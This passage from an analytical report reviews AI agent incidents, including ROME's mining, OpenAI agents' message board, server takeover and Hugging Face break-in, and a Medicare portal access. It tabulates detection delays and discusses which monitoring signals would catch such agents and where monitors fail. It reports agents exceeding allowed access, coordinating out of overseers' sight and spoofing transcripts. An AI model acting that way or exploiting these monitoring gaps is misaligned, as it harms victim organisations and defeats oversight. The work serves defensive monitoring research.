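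Two other cases took longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. OpenAI did not learn of it until August. The test incidents mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic's models reached outside organisations, dated back to April but did not come to light until July.

The table lists the stages of the OpenAI case separately because staff noticed parts of it long before they understood all of it. Delays are measured from the start of the activity.

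| Case | Activity | Discovery | Revealing signal | Discoverer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | During training, by December 2025 | Undated | Firewall alerts about internal probing and mining-like traffic | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then the training team | Unknown |
| OpenAI: message board | From 12 May | About 26 May | Messages and forbidden internet access | An OpenAI team | Two weeks |
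| OpenAI: port sweep | 26–27 June | 27 June | Many connection attempts | OpenAI's monitoring tool | A day at most |
| OpenAI: control of package server | From 26 June | 5 July | Server outage | OpenAI's monitoring and responders | Nine days |
| Break-in, as Hugging Face saw it | 11–13 July | By 16 July | Several security alerts together | Hugging Face | Five days at most |
| Break-in, as OpenAI saw it | 11–13 July | 20 July | Matching credentials, account and server name | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Nine days |
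| OpenAI: later internal activity | 19 July | 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Less than a day |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Unclear | Unclear | Six to eleven weeks |
| Anthropic: security tests | From April | July | Unclear | Anthropic | Two to four months for the earliest |

OpenAI's main problem was the delay between noticing something odd and recognising how serious it was, which took up most of the available time. Its staff had seen the message board about 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face, and the port-sweep alert came 14 days before. A more sensitive detector would not have solved this problem.

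OpenAI's three dated alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all fell at weekends. With only three dates, this may be a coincidence, but agents keep working at weekends, when fewer people are usually available to assess an alert.

Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, but neither of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. An intruder that takes thousands of actions gives detectors many more chances to catch it than one that is only briefly present.

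### What to check when the credentials are valid

Better identity records would have helped the investigators in these cases, though checking an agent's identity would not have stopped the misuse. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared a credential for the package server, so investigators could not tell from it which agent had made a request. Giving each run its own credential would let responders trace an alert to a run much faster, but it would not reveal misuse.

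#### Destinations

The addresses an agent contacts are strong evidence of misuse if its task requires only a few. A programming agent in training has no reason to contact a mining service, which is why the firewall worked well for ROME. OpenAI's package server was harder to monitor because it was meant to fetch material for agents. An operator of such a server would need to record which agent requested each item and where the item came from. Even then, requests to Hugging Face would not stand out, because AI developers use it all the time.

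The direction of the traffic may be more revealing. The agents only needed to fetch packages from the server, so an alert whenever an agent created a file or folder there could have exposed the message board on its first day. Some legitimate build tools also save files to such servers, so the operator would have to exempt them.

#### Use of resources

The outage on 4 July was a kind of resource signal, but it came eight days after the agents took control of the server. A limit on requests per agent could have triggered an alert earlier, although installing a large program also produces many requests.

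An operator can also look for agents on long, unsuccessful runs. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Most agents on such runs may be behaving properly, but these runs are a sensible place for a small team of analysts to start.

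#### Agreement with the assigned task

Mining serves no ordinary programming task, so a reviewer that compared ROME's actions with its prompts should have found the mismatch easily. But reviewing every episode would produce many false alarms. If 20,000 sandboxes ran at once and each episode lasted ten minutes, there would be 2.88 million episodes a day. At 3.8 per cent, the lowest false-positive rate that Abbasi and colleagues measured for AlignmentCheck, the reviewer would wrongly flag about 109,000 of them. If it examined only 200 episodes that had already set off the firewall, it would wrongly flag about eight. The real number might be higher, because the reviewer may be more likely to wrongly flag episodes with unusual traffic.

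ExploitGym is a harder case because hacking is the assigned task. After the incident, OpenAI tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, on some of the agents' runs. In these preliminary tests, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run, but OpenAI gives no false-positive rate. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and a detector that flags both the assigned work and the misuse cannot distinguish between them.

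A written list of the machines that each test may attack would better separate permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Hugging Face would not have been on the list, so any attempt to break into it would have violated the rule, even if the techniques resembled those in the test. The operator would also have to keep the evidence where agents cannot alter it. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts examined by the outside investigators were spoofed, although OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read.

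A monitor looking for deliberate damage might have missed the agent. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He described it as exploring what it could do, with some caution.

### Few cases, and companies chose what to publish

These cases are too few to give a base rate, and they come from unusual conditions. ROME was still in training, and OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models it was testing. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. An ordinary company's agents might therefore misbehave much less often, but the company might also have fewer people watching them.

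The cases are difficult to count. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later classified incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. A reader of the earlier account could have counted several incidents as one.

The developer usually controls both the evidence of an agent's misuse and the decision to publish it. Alibaba's team reported ROME's behaviour in a section on training data. The Hugging Face attack became public because the victim announced it, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. If an agent wastes only its owner's compute, there is no outside victim to disclose the incident.

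Undiscovered cases are missing here too, as they are from counts of thefts, so the published delays are probably too short.

Searching old records can reveal some of the missing cases. After the attack, OpenAI used language models to review millions of past runs. It found that, over part of one training run, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. Other developers could search their records the same way, but outsiders would still depend on them to report the results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to give independent researchers deep access after such incidents. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days its staff and Redwood's spent at OpenAI.
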